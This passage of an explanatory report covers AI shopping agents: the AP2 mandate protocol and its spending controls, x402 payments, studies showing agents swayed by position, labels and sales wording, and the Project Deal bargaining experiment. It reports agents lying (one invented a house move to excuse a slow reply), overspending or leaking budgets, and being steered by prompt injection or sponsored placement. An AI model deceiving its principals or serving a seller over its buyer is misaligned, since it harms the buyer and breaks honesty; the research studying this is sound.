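The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a wallet. AP2 allows one company to fill several roles, so an assistant provider could run both the agent and the wallet. Dividing the record in two also means that the shop doesn't need to know the buyer would have gone up to $150, because the shop checks the basket while the payment companies check the money.

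Where the table lists "buyer", AP2 also lets the assistant provider sign with its own key after obtaining the buyer's consent. The shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the buyer agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key the buyer controls.

### When the buyer is present, and when they are away

If the buyer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the shop signs an offer containing the items and the price. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the buyer and obtains consent. AP2 forbids using a language model to run this screen, because a manipulated agent might otherwise display $119 while the buyer signed for $519. After the buyer passes a fingerprint or similar check, the trusted surface signs both mandates.

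The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token. The token and the checkout mandate go to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own offer using a hash, a short code computed from a document's contents. If even one digit of the price is different, the codes won't match. The payment processor makes sure the token belongs to this order, and the shop and the processor return signed receipts.

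All this adds little to a normal online purchase. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often be enough when the buyer approves the final order. Mandates are more useful when the buyer is away.

Suppose the buyer has chosen an exact model and says, "Buy these if either of these two shops drops them below $120 before Friday." The agent has to state what it thinks it should buy, and the buyer has to confirm. The buyer then signs open mandates that specify the product, the two shops, the price limit and the deadline. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent that obtained a copy couldn't use them.

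On Thursday, one of the shops cuts the price to $115. The agent puts the headphones in a basket, gets the shop's signed offer, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them along with the buyer's open mandates. The credential provider has to check that the amount, payee and date fall within the buyer's limits, and the shop has to check that the product and seller do. If either can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can return an error and bring the buyer back to approve the order.

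The earlier request for "wireless headphones under $150" is harder to put in a mandate. The product condition in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the identification codes of acceptable items, so it can specify three models of headphones but not "comfortable" or "decent for the train". The agent has to turn the request into a list for the buyer to approve, which leaves the buyer with some of the work they wanted to avoid. A mandate without the list is easier to write, but the agent could then buy something other than headphones within the price limit. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, though each one needs an exact test that ordinary software can run.

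### Comparing the limits

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It is designed to limit the damage when an agent goes wrong, and each control does this for a different kind of failure.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitute card number | The shop or the agent leaking the real number | A bad purchase made with the substitute |
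| Approval of each order | An order the buyer has never seen | The buyer approving without reading |
| Cap on one payment | A single huge charge | Several charges, each below the cap |
| Budget for many payments | Small charges adding up to a large one | Poor purchases within the budget |
| List of permitted sellers | Payment to a fake or unknown shop | A bad deal from a permitted shop |
| List of permitted products | The wrong item in the basket | A listed item that doesn't suit the buyer |
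| Expiry date | Use of an old, forgotten permission | Misuse before the deadline |
| Single-use token | A thief or a faulty agent charging it again | A mistaken first purchase |
| Prefunded balance | Losses beyond the money in the wallet | Loss of everything in it |

A cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending as a budget does. Suppose a company lets an agent replace broken headsets, making at most one payment a month and twelve in total, with a cap of $150 on each. The agent could spend $1,800 in a year within these limits. Adding a $1,000 budget would stop it after six $150 payments, because the remaining $100 wouldn't cover a seventh. Enforcing the budget requires adding up earlier payments. The credential provider or the card network is better placed to do this than a shop, which sees only its own sales.

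A faulty agent might also use one permission for several orders at once. Two shops could each receive a valid-looking order for headphones before either learned about the other. AP2 requires that the agent not sign a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, and that the language model be unable to tamper with those receipts. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This is a weakness in a design that treats the agent as a possible attacker, because the compulsory protection depends on the software around the model working correctly.

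The longer an agent's permission to buy lasts, the more time there is for the buyer to change their mind or for someone to attack the agent. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. In one of its examples, the buyer lets the agent buy a particular pair of gold trainers for up to $200, and the permission lasts an hour. That is plenty of time to buy something already available. But people often want to leave an agent to work unattended because they are waiting for something, such as a lower price or the release of concert tickets, and that may take weeks.

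Systems can misinterpret even a simple spending cap. AP2's definition of a price range requires amounts in whole cents, but the example beside it gives the maximum as 100.50. If one system read a number as cents and another read it as dollars, their limits would differ by a factor of 100. The documentation error is small, but shops and payment companies will need to test that their systems read limits the same way.

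ChatGPT Wallet requires the buyer to approve every order, which can replace several of these controls because the buyer can reject a bad seller, price or product on one screen. That works only if the buyer looks closely. Preset limits don't depend on anyone's attention at the time of purchase, but they can catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

### Prefunded wallets and stablecoins

A buyer can also restrict an agent to a wallet with little money in it. If the wallet holds $150 and has no link to a bank account or card, the buyer can lose at most $150, even if the agent ignores every instruction. Stripe's Link balance, which agents can use to buy software tools, limits losses in the same way as long as it doesn't refill automatically. But the balance may be too small when the buyer needs it, and someone has to keep topping it up.

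Companies other than the assistant providers also supply wallets. *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) describes PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay unveiled in July 2026. It is meant for people without technical skills, who can connect it to Claude or ChatGPT. A separate wallet could make it easier to change assistants. It also puts another company between the agent and the user's money.

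Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They can do this through x402, a protocol named after 402, the "payment required" code that websites can send. An agent writing a report on headphones might request a page of sales data. The site replies with the 402 code and a price, say five cents. The agent's wallet authorises the transfer, the agent repeats the request with proof of payment, and the site sends the data. Nobody has to open an account or fill in a card form. Payments this small are impractical by card, because the fixed part of the card fee can be larger than the price.

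The buyer gives up some protection in exchange. A cardholder who receives nothing can ask the bank for a chargeback, but no bank can reverse an x402 payment. Once the transfer is complete, the buyer depends on the seller to return the money. This matters much more for a $145 pair of headphones than for a five-cent page. AP2 includes sample code for using its mandates with x402, which lets a buyer block payments that break the limits but not recover completed ones.

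### What a valid mandate proves

A valid mandate is evidence that the buyer, or a provider acting for them, authorised an order or a set of conditions, but not that the order was a good one. In the earlier example of two equally suitable pairs, one cost $119, but the agent ordered the other for $145 because its seller paid a commission. That order would pass every check in AP2, because the price is under $150, the product is on the list, and the signatures are genuine. An order would also pass if a planted instruction had pushed the agent towards the worst of the permitted products.

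Misunderstandings can also arise before anyone signs. AP2 leaves the agent to work out what the buyer wants and draft the mandate. Suppose a buyer asks for headphones that don't hurt when worn with glasses, and the agent lists three well-reviewed models under $150. The buyer may approve the list without noticing that it omits the requirement about glasses, especially if all three models look plausible.

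If the headphones turn out to be painful, the agent or the shop may be able to produce the signed record. AP2 describes how to verify the record during a dispute, but it sets no rules for keeping or retrieving it and doesn't determine who pays. If the record is available, it would help the shop show that the buyer had agreed to this model at this price, but it would contain nothing about the glasses.

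## Do agents choose what the buyer would want?

A signed mandate can show that an order stayed within the buyer's limits, but hundreds of orders might do that, some much better for the buyer than others. Recent agents usually find the best product when the instructions make clear which one is best and the shop presents its products neutrally. They do much worse when the shop promotes a different one. When products are similarly good, agents are also influenced by details few buyers would care about, such as which row a product is in. Buyers also leave much of what matters to them out of their instructions, so the agent has to ask or guess.

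### A mock shop with eight products

The most detailed experiments come from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which Amine Allouah and four co-authors released in 2025 and revised that December. They built ACES, a simulated online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot showing each product's title, price, star rating and number of reviews, and puts one product in the basket. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 or earlier in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, using products they found on Amazon. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these respond slowly.

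Some of the tests had one right answer. The buyer asked for a colour, brand or budget that only one product matched, or the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model failed four of the tests.

| Model | Asked for a colour | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 stars higher |
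| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13.5% | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.4% | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every model chose the right brand every time, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 went over budget, which it did 4% of the time. Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product four times as often as the version before it. GPT-4o found the better-rated product only 28% of the time, which is still more than twice as often as chance.

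Some of these failures hardly matter, since missing a 1% discount on a $119 pair of headphones would cost a buyer only $1.19. The agents' explanations are more worrying. Sometimes the model failed to detect the price difference. At other times it identified the one cheaper product among eight identical ones but rejected it, citing a preference for the "standard" price or a possible display error. A 1% discount is hardly a reason for suspicion, though a very low price in a real shop can be.

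### What a place in the top row is worth

Most shopping has no single right answer. In the main ACES experiment, the agent was instructed to choose something suitable for a typical person, on behalf of a customer with no particular requirements. The software shuffled the products between trials and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because these changes were random, any change that consistently went with a product being chosen more often must have caused the increase. The same reasoning applies to position effects, which are changes in how often the agent picks a product due only to where it appears.

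The authors measured each influence with a conditional logit model. It gives every product a score, U, by adding up separate contributions from its row, column, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j from the eight is then

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)].

Fitting this formula to nearly 4,000 choices per model gives a coefficient for each influence. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row was 1.224. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top made the odds of the agent choosing it about 3.4 times as high.

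Suppose all eight products are identical and the columns make no difference. The four bottom-row products then have a weight of 1 each and the four top-row products a weight of 3.4 each, for a total of 17.6. The agent chooses each top-row product about 19% of the time (3.4/17.6) and each bottom-row product about 6% of the time (1/17.6), so the top row gets 77% of the sales.

Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the far-left column, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns, and Gemini chose products in the second column less often. A seller therefore can't buy one slot that works best with every agent.

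The same statistical model can express the effect of position as an equivalent change in price. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.623, so a move to the top row offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13. By that estimate, Claude would be as likely to choose a pair of headphones at $119 in the bottom row as the same pair at $253 in the top row. This extrapolates somewhat, because most of the randomised prices were within a factor of 1.8 of the original. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row offset a price increase of only 17%.

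### Labels, instructions and updates

ACES also attached labels at random. For a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the next table shows the new rate after one change. ACES ran the experiment twice, once with the screenshot and once with a plain text list of the same data.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label, screenshot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
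| "Sponsored" label, text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label, screenshot | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Overall Pick" label, text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher, screenshot | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher, text list | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |

The agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but gave a lot of weight to the shop's own endorsement, although the shop also has an interest in what they buy. Advertising can still help a product despite the penalty, because an advertiser usually gets a better position too. For Claude Sonnet 4, the benefit of the top row was nine times the size of the penalty for the label.

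Position effects persisted when the models received products as a text list, so they are not just a result of how models read pictures. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times higher when it was in first place than in last, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place. This matters for the structured checkouts described in the previous section, because somebody still has to decide the order of the products when sending labelled data.

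Buyers seem to gain more by telling an agent what they want than by telling it what to ignore. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the top-row coefficient only a little, from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding that the user was price sensitive had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 became over three times as sensitive to price, its top-row coefficient fell to 0.60, and the "Overall Pick" label no longer had any measurable effect.

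The biases also moved without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished model. The preview had almost no preference between rows, while its replacement clearly favoured the top one. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of its share of choices, and the most popular desk lamp and toilet paper changed too, though the products on offer had not. Someone who gives the same instruction two months running could get a different product because of an update they never heard about. (What happens to a market when many buyers' agents switch at once is a question for a later section.)

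### Writing for the agent

Sellers can respond to agents' choices by rewriting their listings. The ACES study gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the shop, the features of one randomly chosen product and each competitor's share of choices, then asked it to write a better title for the product without inventing features. The study then reran the same 200 trials with the new title.

The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had very large ones. One rewrite took a desk mat's title that began "Leather Desk Pad Protector", added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. The mat's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 2 with Gemini, though the Gemini rise could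 have been chance.

This may not hurt the buyer, since a title that puts the useful facts first could help an agent find the right product. But only one seller rewrote its title in these trials. If all eight had done so, the gains might have cancelled out, leaving the buyer no better or worse off.

Other wording sways agents even though it carries little or no information. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this effect by offering agents two matched products, adding one sentence to the description of one of them, and raising that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point shows how much the sentence is worth. When prices were equal, six of the sentences or framings each led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about $2 to $25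 on a $119 pair of headphones. One of the most valuable framings put "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other, although both sentences state the same fact. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o, were already old.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found the same weakness in newer models on a different shopping task. The agents chose between software tools, such as two services for sending email, based on descriptions written by the providers. Adding a lot of praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The praise also increased how often GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool that couldn't do the job because its numerical limit was too small, from 16% of the time to 51%.

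As a remedy, Wang also tested removing the sales text and listing the limits as separate data fields. GPT-5.4-nano then chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% when praise and limits were mixed in prose. A warning in the agent's instructions that some providers were commercial partners made a difference for only one of five models.

### Do newer models still have these biases?

They do, but the effects of a product's position have become harder to predict. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports later results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affected the agents' choices, though the effect differed between models. The agents were also still less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose the shop's picks.

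Results from 2026 appear to conflict on how much a listing's position affects an agent's choice. When Wang gave the two GPT-5.4 models identical listings, they chose the first about 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias, choosing the first only 21% of the time. Yet *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, found that position had little effect on most models. Across all of them, a hotel was only 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended in fifth place than in first. The exception was the old Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

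Much of the difference probably depends on how much other information the agent had. Hotels differ in price, reviews and much more, while identical listings give an agent no basis for choosing. Wang's data support this, since GPT-5.4-nano's preference for a position vanished whenever one tool didn't cover the region or language the user needed. The amount of reasoning matters too. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to reason less. Agents were also least likely to inspect products in the middle of a list, and more reasoning reduced this tendency in every model that showed it.

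So agents that think harder are fairly resistant to the order of a short list. But real shops do more than put products in order, and the results are much worse when a test reflects this. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces covering areas such as groceries, lodging and general retail. Each request had exactly one best answer among about 70 products. The agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace with the same goods and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, biased rankings, preselected extras and "drip pricing", which reveals part of the cost late.

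Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the shops that used the techniques. The strongest model in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues then tested the techniques one at a time in the general store, where this model scored 100% without them. Sponsored placement alone cut its score to 63.3%, not far above the 51.7% it scored with all eight.

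That seems to conflict with the ACES finding that agents penalize sponsored products, but ACES separated the label from the position. In a real shop the two come together, and the effect of the position seems to outweigh that of the label. In one of the CAVEAT tests, Li and colleagues moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

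The benchmark is harsher than most real shopping. Its shop never promoted the best product, whereas real advertisers sometimes sell good ones. An agent also got no credit for buying the second-best of 70 products, so a buyer might be happy with many of these "failures". Still, sponsored slots are ordinary in real shops, and they caused most of the drop in performance.

More reasoning also helped a lot here. On its high setting, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in the steered general store 90.0% of the time, up from 51.7% on the low setting. Li and colleagues then enlarged the shop to 2,112 products over 88 pages. On the high setting, the model still scored 90.0% in the neutral version, but it failed all 50 attempts in the steered version. Each time it stopped on the first page with a product that met the buyer's requirements but wasn't the best available.

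Those failures look fixable. The team wrote a procedure that makes the agent identify the buyer's objective before it browses and check its decision before it buys, which raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score in the large steered shop from zero to 80.0%. A small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% with the same procedure on the easier tasks, so the procedure needs a model capable of following it. It also takes more work per purchase. A provider that offers a free shopping agent therefore has a reason to choose the cheaper setting, and the buyer would have trouble noticing.

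### Are people any better?

Human shoppers also respond to rankings, badges and "only a few left" notices, and findings differ on whether people or agents are more easily influenced. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found people less sensitive to changes in order, price, rating or wording than all 17 models it tested. On average, each change moved people's choices by about 7 percentage points. Changing the order moved them by 4 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while some agents chose almost entirely by order.

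Wadi and Ma used field data on real consumers and found the opposite for the first stage of shopping. A low rank made both people and agents less likely to look at a product, but it affected agents less. Agents also searched more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports stronger position bias in people than in most models when each chose independently. The setting probably explains much of this. People get tired of scrolling, which shows up much more in field data than in a short experiment where they are asked to compare a few products.

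Human shoppers have different biases. One trusts reviews, another always buys the cheapest option, and a third likes a particular brand, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Millions of agents running the same model share the same biases, which makes a trick that works on the model far more valuable to a seller than one that works only on some people.

Telling an agent to act like a customer does not necessarily make it a good stand-in for one. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), models played real customers using Amazon's assistant Rufus. The models explored the shop more systematically than the people had, chose different products, and rarely reported frustration.

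### Tastes that nobody stated

The requests in CAVEAT had enough detail to determine one best product. Ordinary requests, such as "wireless headphones under $150", don't, so the agent needs some way to fill in the missing details.

An agent can choose for a typical person, as the ACES instructions told it to. This is reasonable for toothpaste, but for headphones it gives everyone much the same pair, including people who find that pair painful to wear. The agent can also infer tastes from past purchases, which works unless the buyer is shopping for someone else. Or it can ask the buyer, but if it asks about everything, delegating saves the buyer little effort.

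A sensible rule is for the agent to ask only when the likely answers would lead to different products and a mistake would be a nuisance to undo. Suppose one headphone buyer in five wears glasses, and the best-reviewed pair is painful to wear with them. An agent that never asks will cause a return in about one order out of five. Asking whether the buyer wears glasses takes ten seconds and would prevent nearly all of those returns. If returns are free, it probably isn't worth asking whether the buyer prefers black or dark grey.

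Models can detect when they have too little information to choose a product, at least when they have the option of reporting it. When *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 sets of products without a buyer's request, both replied every time that they had insufficient information. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the study's reference product in 44.7% of cases with the real request and 13.3% with a request from a different case, so it was using what the buyer wrote. With the real request, it matched the reference 63% of the time when it picked a product, but it declined to pick one in 55 of 188 cases, and an agent whose job is to finish the purchase has less room to decline.

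Agents may also read a preference into a request that doesn't express one. Li and colleagues asked for laptops that were light and had a long battery life, without indicating which mattered more, and changed only the order of the two. GPT-5.6-Sol bought the laptop that was best on the quality mentioned first in 45 of 50 trials with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanations described that quality as the user's priority, though few people who write "light, with a long battery life" intend the order as a ranking.

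An agent can steer a buyer through the questions it asks. If it asks about noise cancelling and never about comfort, the buyer will tend to end up with headphones that cancel noise well, and those may be the ones that pay a commission. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers, which can't show how real people would respond. It cites an experiment with 2,012 people in which participants chose sponsored e-books far more often when a chatbot tried to persuade them than with ordinary search placement. The persuaded participants were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so it is unclear whether the persuasion left them worse off.

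### What a description gives away

Buyers can supply missing preferences by telling the agent more about themselves, but Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, found that a seller may then be able to work out from the agent's behaviour how much the buyer would pay. This is because an agent that knows whom it is shopping for behaves like that person, which they call role coherence.

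In their experiment, a buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a description of its customer and no budget. The six descriptions ranged from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, and the researchers assigned each a maximum price between $50 and $500. In the other half, the agent had only a budget, which it was told to keep secret. Another AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

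With the descriptions, the estimate rose by $100 on average for every extra $100 the customer was supposed to be willing to pay, compared with only $21 with the secret budgets. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets.

Removing jobs, hobbies, possessions and references to money from the transcripts to hide the customer's identity barely helped, and the estimates still rose by $93 per $100. The way the agent shopped gave the customer away. The student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and showed no hesitation at $399.99. Telling the agent to be discreet wouldn't solve this, because it revealed no secret and was acting as a helpful representative of that customer would.

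No real customers took part, so the "true" maximum prices were the authors' guesses, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader. The result may largely reflect stereotypes that the model and the authors share. The model's estimates matched the authors' guesses less closely where the stereotype was less clear. Three customer descriptions, each assigned a $300 limit, produced average estimates of about $290, $386 and $480. The seller also never used the estimates to raise a price.

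The risk to buyers depends on how the agent shops. An agent that reads posted prices on a web page reveals much less about the buyer than one that chats with the seller's agent. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an anonymous intermediary between the two agents, rotating the profiles that agents use, or pooling many customers' requests, all of which would make the service less personal.

The stereotypes can also affect what the agent buys. A graduate student who has saved for a year to buy excellent headphones could describe themselves honestly and get an agent that favors cheaper models, even when a better pair is only $40 more. Stating a budget would correct that, but the agent would then have one more fact to keep private.

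## What happens when agents bargain with other agents?

Agents can already haggle with each other and close deals over real goods. In the experiments so far, the person with the weaker agent usually got a worse price and had no easy way to tell. Markets with many agents also had problems that can't arise between just two bargainers, such as buyers taking whichever offer arrived first. This evidence comes almost entirely from experiments because most shops set fixed prices.

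### Project Deal

Only one of these experiments used real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, 69 employees in the San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each person started with $100. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted, what prices they had in mind and how they liked to negotiate, and used the answers as instructions for that person's agent. After that, nobody could intervene. The agents posted items in a chat channel, made offers and closed deals without checking with the people they represented.

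Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which copy's deals would be carried out. It was one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

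The table compares the two models. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. The last column is calculated from the p-values, so it is approximate.

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
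| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

The average item cost about $20, so a stronger agent was worth roughly 12% or 13% of the price, whether it was buying or selling. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The ranges are wide, though, and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its apparent skill at haggling came from searching.

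People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, against 4.05 for deals made by Opus. These ratings were unlikely to reveal much, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't see that another agent would have got $65. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets after seeing them together, which was a better test. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out that people noticed a little.

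Asking an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had named in the interview. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to.

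Some agents made stranger mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog when it apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up.

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which built the agents, and they would meet their trading partners at the office. One told his agent to be nice because the buyers were his colleagues. Nobody was running a business, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. The experiment had no market in which people haggled for themselves, so it shows that a better agent outperforms a worse one, but not that either outperforms people bargaining for themselves.

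### Budgets and bad deals

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger simulation, also found that stronger models got better prices, though mostly when selling. It paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

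When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off. Three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than that buyer when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and received 6.9% to 14.1% less than its copy did when they sold to it. The weaker models may have lost less as buyers because they had less to lose. A buyer who pays full price misses only the 6% discount that a good buyer gets, whereas a seller can be talked down much further. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so a few houses dominate the figures, and the results may not apply to cheaper goods such as headphones.

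The agents also made deals they should have refused:

| Model | Went over the buyer's budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, including cases in which it was also below the seller's cost and the agent should have walked away. Some agents also kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

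The cap described earlier, enforced by a payment processor, would block the purchases that went over budget. It wouldn't prevent another failure that Zhu and colleagues found, in which buying agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the agent's budget and the agent revealed it. Suppose a user allows $143 for headphones that retail at $119. If the agent reveals that figure, the seller can quote $140, and the payment will pass every check. The newer models in the study didn't overpay in this way.

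Agents with low budgets also got larger discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents try less hard when they have money to spare. That may be true, but the budget limit itself creates part of the gap. A buyer who can't pay more than $100 for the $119 headphones either gets at least 16% off or doesn't buy them, and failed negotiations don't count towards the average discount.

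### Sending someone who won't compromise

A low limit can also improve the price by changing what the seller does. The classic account is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling. It treats bargaining as a matter of tactics, with each side acting on what it expects the other to accept. A bargainer who visibly can't give way may therefore do better than one who can. A bargainer can get into that position by sending a delegate with different incentives.

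Suppose the seller of a used bike would take anything above $40, and the buyer would pay up to $100. If they split the difference, the price is $70. Now suppose the buyer sends a delegate who earns a bonus only if the price is $50 or less. The buyer would pay $55, but the delegate has no reason to agree to it. If the seller knows about the bonus and can't reach the buyer, the seller has to choose between $50 and no sale. The seller does better by accepting $50, which is $10 above the minimum, and the buyer saves $20, less the bonus.

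The tactic can also backfire. If the seller's real minimum is $60, the delegate loses a deal that would have suited both sides. If the seller has also sent a delegate who can't go below $90, the two will never agree. The tactic also doesn't remove the ordinary principal-agent problem, since a delegate who cares only about the bonus may accept a bike with a cracked frame. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines this combination from the seller's side, where one contract must both motivate an intermediary and strengthen the seller's position against the buyer.

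Instructions can make a software agent as stubborn as a human negotiator working for a bonus. An agent can easily write "I can't go above $50," but the seller may suspect that the buyer will raise the limit tomorrow. A signed mandate could prove that the limit exists. However, AP2, the payment protocol described earlier, hides spending limits from the shop, and a buyer can always sign a second mandate. Showing the limit helps the buyer only when it is lower than the price the buyer would otherwise pay. If a shop sees a $143 limit for $119 headphones, it has a reason to charge more.

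More capable systems might be able to bind themselves in ways people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes hypothetical AI agents that constrain their own later choices and let the other side verify those constraints, for example by handing the negotiation to a successor with fixed rules. Today's shopping agents don't work this way.

An assistant provider might get a similar advantage from its size. A provider that bargains for millions of buyers has reason to refuse a bad offer that a single buyer would accept, because sellers would learn from every concession. This could lower prices for its users as a group, but the person who badly wanted that bike would go without it.

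### A market of restaurants

In a larger market, a buyer's agent also has to decide which sellers to contact. To study this, Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which agents represent up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a directory, messages some of the restaurants, receives offers from their agents and pays for one.

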